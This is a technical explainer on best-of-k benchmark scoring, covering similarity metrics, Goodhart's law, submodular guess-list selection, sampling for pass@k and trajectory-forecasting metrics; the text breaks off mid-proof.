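# Best-of-k scoring in benchmark competitions: how multiple guesses and similarity metrics reward coverage over accuracy

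## How a best-of-k score is computed and why organisers use one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to compare machine-learning systems. Most benchmarks take one answer per question, but some accept up to k answers and count only the one closest to the truth. This is called a best-of-k score. The ImageNet image-recognition contest used one in the 2010s, as did a 2023 contest to recover phrases planted in a language model, and tests of program-writing models use one routinely. Most of the problems with these scores arise because they reward a contestant for including a good answer, whether or not the contestant could have identified it.

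Suppose the true answer to a question is the four-digit code 4719. The organiser scores each guess with a similarity measure, a function that gives partial credit from 0 to 1 for how close an answer is to the truth. In this example, the measure is the share of digits in the right place. A contestant submits a guess set of three incorrect codes: 4722, 4019 and 8888. The first has two digits right and scores 0.5, the second has three right and scores 0.75, and the third scores 0. The best-of-3 score is the highest of these, 0.75. The contestant would have scored 0.5 if only the first answer counted (first-guess accuracy), and the average of the three is about 0.42.

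Questions can also have more than one true answer. Let 8850 be a second correct code. The guess 8888, worthless a moment ago, matches it in two places, and the other guesses match it nowhere, so the second code earns 0.5 and the average over both codes is 0.625. In general, for a set Y of true answers and a guess set X,

$$\text{score}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\ \max_{x\in X}\ \text{sim}(x,y)$$

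and the benchmark averages this over its questions. For each true answer one finds the nearest guess, notes how near it is, and takes the mean. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give this formula for the 2023 contest and call it a one-sided Chamfer distance, a term from geometry for comparing two clouds of points by their nearest neighbours. (Strictly it is a similarity, since higher is better.) It is one-sided because the sum runs over the true answers only. A two-sided version would also run over the guesses and measure how far each lies from the nearest truth, and then a stray guess would hurt.

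If the similarity measure is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the maximum is 1 whenever any guess is correct, so the score is the share of questions with at least one correct guess. Top-5 accuracy in image classification works this way. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, states the measure as an error. Each of the five submitted labels has error 0 if it matches the photograph's label and 1 if it does not, and the photograph's error is the smallest of the five. The smallest error is one minus the largest similarity, so the two formulas are equivalent.

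Pass@k, the usual measure for models that write programs, is another case. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does. No reference program enters the comparison: the tests play the part of y, and sim(x, y) is 1 if program x passes them. (Estimating that probability takes some care, since a single draw of k programs is noisy.)

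### Partial credit for text

Organisers of text contests often want a looser measure than exact match, and they commonly use BLEU, which IBM researchers devised to grade machine translation. Papineni (2002) explains in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that they did so because a sentence has many correct translations, with different word choice and order, and because human judges are slow and expensive. BLEU measures how much of a candidate's wording also occurs in a human translation.

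For example, the truth might be "a guard locked the north gate at dusk" and the guess "the guard locked the north gate". BLEU compares their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, usually for n from 1 to 4. For each n, it calculates precision, the share of the guess's n-grams that also occur in the truth.

| Length of run | Runs in the guess | Runs that count as matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
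| 1 word | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 3 words | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 words | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |

The first row has 5 matches instead of 6 because of clipping, which counts an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the truth. The guess has "the" twice and the truth has it once, so only one "the" counts. Without clipping, a guess that just repeats "the" would have perfect one-word precision.

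BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions. Their product is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.760.

A competitor can still raise precision by submitting only the few words they are sure of, because precision doesn't fall when a guess leaves words out. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty, which Papineni likens to a "cheating detector". The penalty is 1 if the guess is longer than the truth. Otherwise it is e raised to the power 1 − r/c, where r is the length of the truth and c is the length of the guess. With r = 8 and c = 6, the penalty is 0.717 and the BLEU score is 0.760 × 0.717, or 0.54.

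A guess that gets the guard, the lock and the gate right but misses the time of day therefore earns over half marks, which seems fair. But BLEU compares only wording. "Somebody bolted that northern entrance around nightfall" is a tolerable paraphrase of the correct sentence, yet it scores 0 because the two share no words.

BLEU was also meant for large bodies of text. The formula in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* adds up the matches over every sentence of the test corpus before dividing, so a lucky overlap in one sentence mostly washes out. A best-of-k contest applies BLEU to one short string at a time and then keeps the highest value, and lucky overlaps are just what a maximum keeps. (On single short strings the four-word precision is often zero, which drags the whole geometric mean to zero, so software for scoring single sentences commonly adds a little to the counts.)

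Other similarity measures also fit the formula. Edit distance counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, and is stricter than BLEU about phrase order. Embedding cosine uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. NIST's *Proceedings 2023* (2023) include a system that used it to rank clinical trials by their closeness to a disorder. Structural similarity compares how the parts of two items are arranged, as with local patterns of light and dark in two images or the syntax trees of two programs.

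### Why organisers allow several guesses

The simplest reason to allow several guesses is that a question can have several true answers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge (2023), each target phrase had ten planted inputs that made the model produce it, and the rules asked for twenty predictions per phrase. But this reason only justifies about as many guesses as there are true answers, and any beyond that need a separate justification.

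ImageNet had a different problem, which was that its answer key was incomplete. Labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have been too expensive, so each photograph carried one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would be marked wrong even though the apple was there. Allowing five labels let a program name both. To check whether this affected the results, the organisers also computed the error of the top label alone, and a graded error that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 because it was the simplest. This is decent evidence that the extra guesses did not harm the rankings in those years, but weaker evidence about a contest whose entrants set out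 to exploit the rule.

Ambiguity explains only part of the credit that a model gains from submitting five labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined photographs where the official label was in a model's top five but was not its first choice, and used human annotators to check whether the official label and the first choice described different objects in the picture. It concluded that top-5 accuracy may overestimate performance and hide mistakes on photographs that show a single object and so are not ambiguous.

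Organisers also want scores to reflect partial progress. On a hard task, an all-or-nothing score can be near zero for every entrant and so fail to rank them. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a code-generation system, criticises pass@1 as binary and hard to interpret early in training. The project therefore also tracks CodeBLEU, which combines BLEU with matches in program structure and data flow, but never uses it to select a model. This is an argument for a graded similarity metric, not for allowing several guesses. Contests often combine the two, which makes it easy to mistake an argument for one as support for the other.

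There is also some evidence that partial credit can mislead badly. A program can closely resemble the reference solution and still fail because of one character. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, compared BLEU scores with test results for programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model. On the four randomly chosen problems they plotted, the scores of working and broken programs overlapped heavily, and broken programs often scored higher than working ones.

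For someone who will use the guesses, the best reason to allow several is that the user can test them and lose only the time it takes to discard the wrong ones. Programmers can often do this because they write tests anyway. Chen and colleagues measured how much the tests help. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of their 164 problems with one program each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem and the researchers used unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. The model had therefore written a working program for another third of the problems, but this way of choosing did not find it without the tests. The 77.5% figure, called pass@100, describes the experience of a user with tests well but badly overstates that of a user without them. Chen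 and colleagues point out that an autocomplete tool has no unit tests and should show one suggestion.

Even a real checker can be too lenient. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) took the same 164 problems, corrected faulty reference solutions and added about 80 times as many tests. Pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%, and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. A larger fall at 100 samples would be expected if each extra program is another chance for a wrong answer to pass a weak test. However, these figures are the largest drops for any model, not averages, so they are only weak evidence for that explanation.

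### What follows from taking the maximum

An extra guess never lowers the score, because the best of a larger set of guesses is at least as good as the best of any smaller set within it. This holds for every true answer, so it also holds for the average. It therefore makes sense for a contestant to fill every slot, even with random guesses. In the four-digit example, a contestant who knows nothing about the code earns 0.10 on average with one random guess, about 0.22 with three under best-of-3, and about 0.43 with twenty under best-of-20. That last score is close to the 0.50 that an informed contestant would earn for a single guess with two digits right.

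Wrong guesses do not lower the score. With 4719 as the only true answer, the contestant could replace 4722 and 8888 with any codes no closer to it than 4019 and still score 0.75. A guess matters only if it is the nearest one to a true answer. So a contestant who was nearly sure of 4019 gets the same score as one who held three incompatible opinions and was lucky with one. Rules that penalise wrong guesses can distinguish the two. In the object-detection task of the same ImageNet contest, where programs drew boxes around objects, the organisers' measure included precision, so it penalised false detections and duplicates as well as missed objects.

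Both properties make the score differ from what the organiser wants to know, and contestants have a reason to exploit the difference. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular wording, which opens *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms, each involving a goal and a measurable proxy for it. In a contest, the goal is knowledge of the true answers, and the proxy is the score.

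Regressional Goodhart is the minimum effect to expect from statistics alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting the highest proxy also selects for lucky noise, so the winner's true quality is predictably lower than it looks. Under a best-of-k score, each guess is another chance to get lucky and only the best one counts, so the top team probably knows less than its score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. When the noise has heavier tails than the goal, it finds that a better score goes with a worse result among the very highest scores. A score capped at 1 cannot have such tails, so luck alone should produce only the weaker effect.

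Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimising a measure leads to cases where its old correlation with the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolating and interpolating. Among entries whose guesses are all honest attempts at the answer, a higher score may well go with more knowledge. But a thorough search for the highest-scoring set of guesses can end at sets that no honest attempt would produce, where nobody has checked whether the correlation holds.

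In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, an organiser who raises k from five to twenty raises scores generally without making contestants any better at the task. Contestants can similarly raise their scores by adding features that merely correlate with good answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting the answers it scores highest then yields longer answers that are no better.

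Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals, such as a contestant competing for prize money. A contestant who cares about the ranking can fill the slots with phrases chosen to resemble many possible correct answers at once, without breaking any rule. Manheim and Garrabrant call the kind caused by incentives a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding them.

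## Choosing a fixed list of guesses: why the best list spreads out

Take a contestant who wants the highest possible score and is unsure of the answer. They have beliefs, meaning a probability p(y) for each possible truth y, and they must hand in all k guesses before learning anything more. The best they can do is pick the guess set X with the highest expected score:

$$F(X)=\sum_{y} p(y)\ \max_{x\in X}\ \text{sim}(x,y)$$

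Each possible answer contributes its similarity to the nearest guess, weighted by the probability that the answer is true. The same formula applies to questions with several true answers, except that the weights are shared among them. If a question has ten true answers, the weight on an answer y is a tenth of the probability that y is among them.

A contestant who gets only one guess can rate each candidate separately and submit the highest-rated one. This doesn't work for a longer list, because only the guess nearest to a given true answer counts, so the value of each guess depends on the others on the list.

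### A worked example

Suppose a question has four possible answers. The contestant gives A a probability of 0.30, A′ 0.26, B 0.24 and C 0.20. A and A′ are nearly the same, such as two wordings of one phrase, and have similarity 0.9. Every other pair has similarity 0.1.

If only exact matches counted, a contestant with two guesses should submit the two most likely answers, A and A′. This pair includes the correct answer with probability 0.56, compared with 0.54 for A and B.

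Partial credit reverses the order:

$$F(A,A')=0.30+0.26+0.24\times 0.1+0.20\times 0.1=0.604$$

$$F(A,B)=0.30+0.26\times 0.9+0.24+0.20\times 0.1=0.794$$

With A on the list, the contestant already earns 0.9 if the truth is A′. Adding A′ raises that to 1, a gain of 0.1 in 26% of cases, which adds 0.026 to the expected score. Adding B raises the credit from 0.1 to 1 in 24% of cases, which adds 0.216. In this example, the gain from a second guess is its probability times the credit still missing if it is correct, so A′ would have to be more than nine times as likely as B to be the better second guess.

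With a third guess, the list A, B and C scores 0.974 on average. Under exact match, the best three guesses would be A, A′ and B, which include the right answer with probability 0.80, compared with 0.74 for A, B and C. The contestant's beliefs are the same in both cases, so the lists differ only because of the scoring rule. Someone who saw 0.974 on a leaderboard would probably not suspect that this contestant's most likely answer is right 30% of the time.

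Now add a generic answer M, which is never correct but has similarity 0.6 to all four possible truths. (How often such answers exist in a real contest depends on the similarity measure.)

| Guess set | Chance that it contains the truth | Expected best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.578 |
| M | 0 | 0.600 |
| A, A′ | 0.56 | 0.604 |
| A, B | 0.54 | 0.794 |
| M, A | 0.30 | 0.798 |
| A, A′, B | 0.80 | 0.820 |
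| M, A, B | 0.54 | 0.894 |
| A, B, C | 0.74 | 0.974 |

M is the best single guess, so a contestant with k = 1 does best by submitting an answer they know is wrong. Partial credit causes this, since there are no extra guesses at k = 1.

M also belongs to the best pair, but by a small margin. Replacing B with M in the pair A and B loses 0.4 of credit if the truth is B, an expected loss of 0.096, and gains 0.5 if the truth is C, an expected gain of 0.100. If M's similarity to the truths were 0.59 instead of 0.6, A and B would be the better pair.

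With three slots, M drops out. A, B and C together earn at least 0.9 credit whichever possibility is true, so M would add nothing. Extra slots eventually replace the generic answer with real candidates in this example because there are few of them. If the contestant had thousands of unrelated possibilities and twenty slots, most possible truths would still have no close guess, and M could keep its place.

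### Why each extra guess adds less

The gain from a new guess shrinks as the list grows. Guess A′ adds 0.574 if it is the only guess, 0.474 if B is already on the list, and 0.026 if both A and B are.

For any beliefs and any similarity measure, the expected gain from adding a guess x never increases as the list grows. For a given truth y, x raises the score only if it is more similar to y than every guess already on the list, and the gain is the difference between its similarity and the previous best. Adding other guesses first can't lower that previous best, so it can't increase the gain from x. The expected gain is a weighted sum of these gains over the possible truths, with nonnegative weights, so it can't increase either.

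Mathematicians call a function of sets submodular if it has diminishing returns, and monotone (or nondecreasing) if adding an element never lowers it. The expected best similarity is both. By contrast, the expected *total* similarity of all the guesses is a sum of separate ratings, so it has no diminishing returns. A contestant scored on that total would choose the k candidates with the highest individual ratings, however alike they were.

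Operations researchers studied the same problem long before anyone ran a benchmark, as a question about where to put warehouses or factories. In *Location of Bank Accounts to Optimize Float*, Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser (1977) describe a version in which a company pays many clients in different cities by cheque and wants to keep its money as long as possible before the cheques clear. The delay depends on the city where the client cashes the cheque and the city of the bank it is drawn on, so the company opens accounts in several well-chosen cities and pays each client from the account that gives the longest delay.

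Nemhauser and Wolsey (1981), in *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions*, write the general problem as choosing K locations to maximise a sum over clients, where each client contributes the profit from the best open location. In the contestant's problem, the clients are possible truths, the locations are guesses, and the profit is p(y) × sim(x, y). One location can serve any number of clients, just as a single guess can earn credit for many possible truths.

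A company can build in places where its clients don't live. *Submodlib* (2022), a software library for problems of this kind, therefore separates the items that need representing from the items available to represent them. The objective doesn't require that a guess could be true, so the second set can include a generic answer like M that is not in the first.

### Building a good list one guess at a time

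A problem of realistic size has too many possible lists to try them all. A contestant choosing 20 guesses from 1,000 candidates would have to compare about 3 × 10⁴¹ lists. There is also no known efficient method that finds the best list in every case. *FLoC* (2025), which uses the same objective to select representative pieces of long videos, notes that the problem is NP-hard, and computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution.

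The usual workaround is the greedy method, which starts with an empty list and keeps adding whichever guess raises the expected score most, until the list is full. With 1,000 candidates and 20 slots, this takes at most 20,000 evaluations.

In the example without M, the greedy method picks A, then B, then C, which is the best list at every length. With M available, it picks M first because M is the best single guess, then adds A and B, and scores 0.894 when 0.974 was possible. It never removes a guess, so it keeps M even after M has stopped being useful.

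There is a limit to how badly this can go. Suppose the best possible list of k guesses scores F\*, and the greedy list so far falls short of it by some gap. If the contestant could add all k guesses from the best list at once, the gap would close. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those k guesses separately come to at least as much as the gain from adding them together. So at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap or more on its own, and the greedy method, which takes the largest gain available, does at least as well. After k steps the remaining gap is at most

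$$\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k}F^{*}<\frac{F^{*}}{e}$$

and the greedy list therefore scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. For three guesses the bound is 70%, and the greedy list in the example got 92%.

Cornuejols and colleagues proved this bound for the bank problem and gave examples where the greedy method does that badly. A more general proof from 1978 covers every monotone submodular function. The result is still used routinely. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), for example, relies on it when choosing up to 60 grading criteria from a pool written by a language model. That selection procedure serves to measure the pool, and a contestant could not use it because it requires access to the reference criteria.

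A contestant who suspects that the first pick will lead to a poor list can try several first picks. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyse a method that tries every possible opening of q guesses, completes each one greedily and keeps the best result. With q = 1 and three slots, the guarantee rises from 70% to 83%. In the example, the method finds the best list when it opens with B or C. Opening with A fails because M is then the best second guess. They also prove that no method with a comparable number of evaluations can guarantee more for submodular functions in general, but they say in a later paper that this leaves the question open for location problems.

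### A test with machine translation

All this assumes the contestant can write down their beliefs. With a language model, an easy substitute is to sample many answers and treat each as equally likely to be the true one. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did this for translation. They sampled 128 English translations of each of 1,000 German sentences, measured how similar each was to the others, and chose four per sentence by several rules. They then scored the four against a human translation with BLEU, the measure of shared wording described above, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

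| How the four translations were chosen | Average BLEU of the four | BLEU of the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Highest individual expected similarity | 35.17 | 39.20 |
| Highest expected best similarity | 31.93 | 44.36 |
| Beam search, a standard method | 34.98 | 43.93 |

The first rule rates each candidate separately, and Jinnai and colleagues report that it often picks near-duplicates. The second approximately maximises the objective in this section. They present it as k-medoids clustering, which looks for k central members of a set. It raised the best-of-four score by about five points and lowered the average by about three. Translation from Russian gave much the same result. The second list would therefore score higher on a benchmark that counted the best of four, although a reader who received one of the four at random would prefer the first.

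The third row shows beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps the likeliest partial versions. It came within half a point of the second rule on the best-of-four score and gave up almost nothing on the average, though its four outputs were far more alike. This may be because the plausible translations of a news sentence are mostly small rewordings of each other, so a handful of them covers the rest well. The second rule was also at a disadvantage because it maximised a different similarity measure from the one Jinnai and colleagues used for scoring. The result is good evidence that rating guesses separately is a poor way to build a list, but weaker evidence that a contestant needs to spread out very far.

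### Chen and Karger's search engine

Document search provided an earlier and cleaner test. Its traditional rule, the probability ranking principle, orders documents by how likely each is to be relevant, which provably maximises the expected number of relevant documents. But Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, pointed out that many searchers need only one relevant document. For them, the system should maximise the probability that at least one of the top n results is relevant.

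The two goals lead to different lists when a query is ambiguous. Someone who searches for "Trojan horse" may want to know about malware or the Trojan War. If malware is the more likely meaning, the traditional rule can fill the page with results about malware and include none about the Trojan War.

Finding the best set of n documents is NP-hard here too, so Chen and Karger used the greedy method, which takes a neat form. Write R₁ and R₂ for the events that the first and second documents are relevant. Then

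$$P(R_1\text{ or }R_2)=P(R_1)+P(\text{not }R_1)\times P(R_2\mid\text{not }R_1)$$

Once the first document is fixed, the choice of the second affects only the last factor. The system should therefore choose the second document assuming that the first was irrelevant, the third assuming that the first two were irrelevant, and so on. If an earlier document was relevant, the searcher is already satisfied and the later ones don't matter.

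Their program rated documents by comparing their words with two word distributions, one for relevant documents and one for irrelevant ones. Each time it listed a document, it updated the irrelevant distribution as if that document were irrelevant. Documents with similar vocabulary then scored lower, so the next choice tended to be about something else, even though the program had no explicit rule favoring variety.

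Chen and Karger tuned the program on one collection and tested it on another, which had 249 search topics and about 528,000 documents from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. They compared it with the traditional rule and with a program that had the opposite goal of making all ten results relevant. At each step, this second program treats the results already picked as relevant.

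| Goal | Topics with at least one relevant result in ten | Topics with ten relevant results in ten | Share of results that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many relevant results as possible (traditional) | 79.1% | 2.0% | 33.3% |
| At least one relevant result | 83.5% | 0.4% | 26.9% |
| All results relevant | 67.1% | 8.4% | 33.7% |

The program that aimed for at least one relevant result and the one that aimed for ten each did best at their own goal. The traditional rule aims for the highest share of relevant results, and on that measure it practically tied with the program that aimed for ten. The program that aimed for one found a relevant result on about 11 more topics than the traditional rule, but returned about a fifth fewer relevant documents overall. The improvement is modest, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.026. On the 50 topics the TREC organisers had identified as difficult,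 success rose from 58% to 62%, a gain of two topics.

Three smaller tests provide evidence that the lists became more varied. The first used a single hand-picked query, "Trojan horse". From Google's top 1,000 results, the program chose a first ten that covered five meanings, compared with three under the traditional rule and two in Google's own ranking. The second used 20 topics that assessors had divided into subtopics, and the share of subtopics covered in the top ten rose from 23.4% to 31.5%. A rival system with a better underlying language model had already reached 46%, so the objective was not the only thing that mattered. In the third, several people had independently judged the same results, and the new lists satisfied more of them. The average rose from 1.28 to 1.62 out of two people in one collection, and from 1.94 to 2.12 out of three in another.

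The authors anticipated the objection that building a system to maximise a metric is "teaching to the test". They agreed that companies had gamed a well-known numerical computing benchmark by adding special code for its test problems, but they blamed the benchmark for not measuring what people wanted. They argued that some searchers really do want at-least-one success. That seems right for search, where the reader can usually recognise the useful result, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a contest whose guesses nobody can check.

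### How far to spread

Both experiments compare the best-of-k goal with its alternatives. How much of the list should go to the less likely possibilities is a separate question.

Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, studied a searcher who needs at least n relevant documents, where Chen and Karger's case is n = 1. They compared the greedy choice with a popular rule of thumb that scores each new document as λ times its relevance minus (1 − λ) times its similarity to the closest document already chosen. Under some simplifying assumptions, chiefly that each document deals with one subtopic, the two agree when λ = n/(n + 1), whatever the length of the list. Relevance and difference therefore count equally when one relevant document is enough, but relevance gets 90% of the weight when the searcher needs nine.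 Variety gets the most weight when only the best answer counts.

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, work out the shares themselves. In their example, someone watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time, and a service recommends a list of films. If the service maximises the total value of everything on the list, it recommends only romances, since each one has a higher expected value than any action film. But the viewer can watch only one film tonight. If the value of films within a genre follows an exponential distribution, the expected value of the best of a films grows roughly like log a. The service then maximises

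$$0.7\log a_1+0.3\log a_2$$

where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of romances and action films. The solution is to divide the list 70/30, so a list of 20 should have 14 romances and 6 action films.

The split depends on how likely an extra item is to be much better than the ones before it. When values have a heavy tail, meaning a rare film is far better than the rest, the likelier genre should get more than 70% of the list. When values have an upper limit, the gain from extra films shrinks faster. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities, which gives about 60/40. If there are only a few possible values, such as right and wrong, the shares approach 50/50 as the list grows.

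A similarity measure has an upper limit of 1, so best-of-k contests resemble the last two cases, and a contestant with many slots should give unlikely families of answers *more* than their proportional share. The exact fractions don't transfer, because these results are for long lists and for items whose values vary independently within a genre, and twenty guesses at a phrase don't quite meet either condition.

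### When spreading does not help

Spreading out the guesses stops helping if the contestant's beliefs concentrate heavily enough on one group of similar answers. If the four probabilities are instead 0.50 for A, 0.46 for A′ and 0.02 each for B and C, A′ is 23 times as likely as B, well above the factor of nine. The best pair is then A and A′, which scores 0.964, against 0.936 for A and B. If the contestant is 97% sure of A and gives the others 1% each, A alone scores 0.981 and a second guess adds at most 0.009. Best-of-k scoring therefore distorts a well-informed contestant's answers very little. The distortion matters most on hard questions, where organisers most like to use this scoring.

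Spreading is also pointless if all the candidates are equally unlike one another. Let every pair have the same similarity s. Then a list scores 1 when it contains the truth and s when it doesn't, so

$$F(X)=s+(1-s)\,P(X\text{ contains the truth})$$

and the contestant should just list the k likeliest answers. Exact match with a single true answer is the case s = 0. If A and A′ in the original example had similarity 0.1 like every other pair, they would again be the best two guesses, at 0.604 against 0.586 for A and B.

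Chen and Karger's lists spread out even though their documents were simply relevant or not, because two documents could both be relevant. In their setting the unknown truth is what the searcher meant, and every document about malware matches the same meaning, so a second malware page is redundant in the way that A′ was. When an exact-match question has one correct answer, two different guesses can never both be right, so they are never redundant.

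Finally, being different is not valuable in itself. B and C differ from each other as much as A and B do, yet as a pair they score 0.496, less than the near-duplicates A and A′. Jinnai and colleagues found the same when they added a penalty for resemblance between the four translations. A mild penalty raised the best-of-four BLEU score from 39.20 to as much as 43.51. The strongest penalty lowered it to 30.93, well below the original 39.20, because the program was choosing bad translations just because they were unusual.

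## Sampling guesses independently: trajectory forecasting and pass@k

The contestant in the previous section could look at the guesses already on the list before adding another, but many systems generate each guess without using the others. A language model that writes ten programs for one task usually starts each from scratch, and many models that forecast a pedestrian's path generate their forecasts the same way. The k guesses are then independent draws from one distribution q. Two draws can be identical, and the designer can choose only q.

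A natural choice would be the designer's honest beliefs about the answer, p. That is rarely the q with the highest best-of-k score.

### The best distribution to draw from

Suppose only exact matches count and each question has one true answer, which is answer i with probability pᵢ. A single draw misses answer i with probability 1 − qᵢ, so all k draws miss it with probability (1 − qᵢ)ᵏ. The expected score is

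$$S(q)=\sum_i p_i\left[1-(1-q_i)^k\right]$$

A small increase in qᵢ raises this score at the rate k pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹. If the rate were higher for one answer than for another with positive probability, moving some probability to the first would help. At the best q, the rate is therefore the same for every answer that q uses, and no unused answer has a higher one. Dividing by k and writing c for the common value gives pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹ = c, and so for k of at least 2

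$$q_i=\max\left(0,\ 1-\left(\frac{c}{p_i}\right)^{1/(k-1)}\right)$$

where c takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that answer i is true and the other k − 1 draws all miss it. One more draw of answer i is worth something only in that event, and the best q makes the event equally likely for every answer in use.

For example, suppose three answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At k = 2 the exponent is 1. If q uses only the first two answers, the probabilities it assigns them sum to 1 when c = 0.156, which gives 0.778 and 0.222. The third answer's probability of 0.1 is below c, so leaving it out was correct.

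| k | Best q | Score of k draws from the best q | Score of k draws from p | Accuracy of one draw from the best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.700 | 0.540 | 0.700 |
| 2 | (0.778, 0.222, 0) | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| 3 | (0.637, 0.322, 0.041) | 0.816 | 0.806 | 0.515 |
| 10 | (0.410, 0.322, 0.268) | 0.988 | 0.944 | 0.378 |

With two draws, the best sampling distribution q is still more concentrated than the beliefs p. By k = 3 it is flatter than p, and it approaches uniform as k grows. At k = 10, replacing p with the best q raises pass@10 from 0.944 to 0.988, which cuts failures by almost four fifths, but it lowers the accuracy of a single draw from 0.54 to 0.38.

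The most likely answer can still be recovered after flattening, because q keeps the answers in the same order as p. Someone who could draw a few hundred times from q and take the most common answer would still be right 70% of the time. A user who takes only one draw would be right less often than with a draw from p.

Independent sampling itself also lowers the score. A fixed list of the two likeliest answers would score 0.9, against 0.744 for the best pair of independent draws, because those two draws give the same answer 65% of the time.

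The usual way to flatten a language model's q is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely. In 2021, OpenAI found that the best temperature for one of its Codex models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Scoring forecasts of where people will go

Self-driving cars need to predict the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles, and the same past can lead to several futures. Most benchmarks for this task therefore accept k predicted paths and use two best-of-k scores. Let yₜ be the true position at time step t, out of T steps, and ŷᵢ,ₜ the position on predicted path i. Then

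$$\text{minADE}_k=\min_{i\le k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_{i,t}-y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE}_k=\min_{i\le k}\ \lVert \hat y_{i,T}-y_T\rVert$$

The minimum average displacement error, minADE, is the mean distance from the true path to the nearest predicted one. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, uses only the endpoints, so the nearest path can differ between the two metrics. Both are distances, usually in metres, so lower is better. Where a dataset records several true futures, the benchmark averages over them, as the formula for text contests averages over true phrases.

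Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, list how many predicted paths the common datasets allow: 20 for the older pedestrian datasets ETH/UCY and SDD, 6 for Argoverse, and 5 or 10 for nuScenes. They doubted that one can learn much about driving from these scores, so they ran four published models in a self-driving car's software, on 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor recordings from the centre of Tartu, Estonia. Their baseline assumes that each pedestrian keeps walking at a constant speed in a constant direction.

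| Model | Error with 1 path (m) | With 5 paths | With 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.605 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.749 | 1.637 | 1.564 |
| SGNet | 1.845 | 1.390 | 1.297 |
| GATraj | 1.871 | 1.133 | 0.918 |

The errors are a version of minADE that the software recalculates as new data arrive. With one path, none of the four learned models beat the baseline. (MUSE-VAE, the one not in the table, had an error of 2.587 and was too slow to produce ten paths.) With ten paths, GATraj's error was 43% below the baseline's, though the baseline still had only one path. The ranking of the three learned models in the table also reverses between one path and ten, with PECNet falling from best to worst and GATraj rising from worst to best. In the early ImageNet contests, allowing five guesses did not change the ranking.

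The test conditions explain part of the poor results with one path. The models were trained on other datasets, and the car's detection software added errors. These conditions affect the comparison with the baseline more than the reversal among the learned models, which were all tested on the same recordings.

Extra paths can also do harm that minADE doesn't measure. Zabolotnii and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian on the pavement. If one of many predicted paths wrongly crosses the road, the car may have to react to it, and a shorter list might not have included that path.

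### Why training on the best of N gives the square root

Some forecasting models use the score as their training objective. For each recorded path, the model draws N predictions, and training reduces only the distance to the nearest one. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved that for large N such a model should learn approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to integrate to 1. A place nine times as likely as another then gets only three times as many draws.

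The proof considers positions on a line and has four steps.

1. Divide the line into small bins of equal width. If the model's distribution puts probability P(b) on bin b, about N × P(b) of the N draws land there.
2. Suppose the true position is in bin b. With n draws scattered evenly over the bin, the average distance to the nearest one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The expected error is therefore proportional to 1/(N × P(b)).
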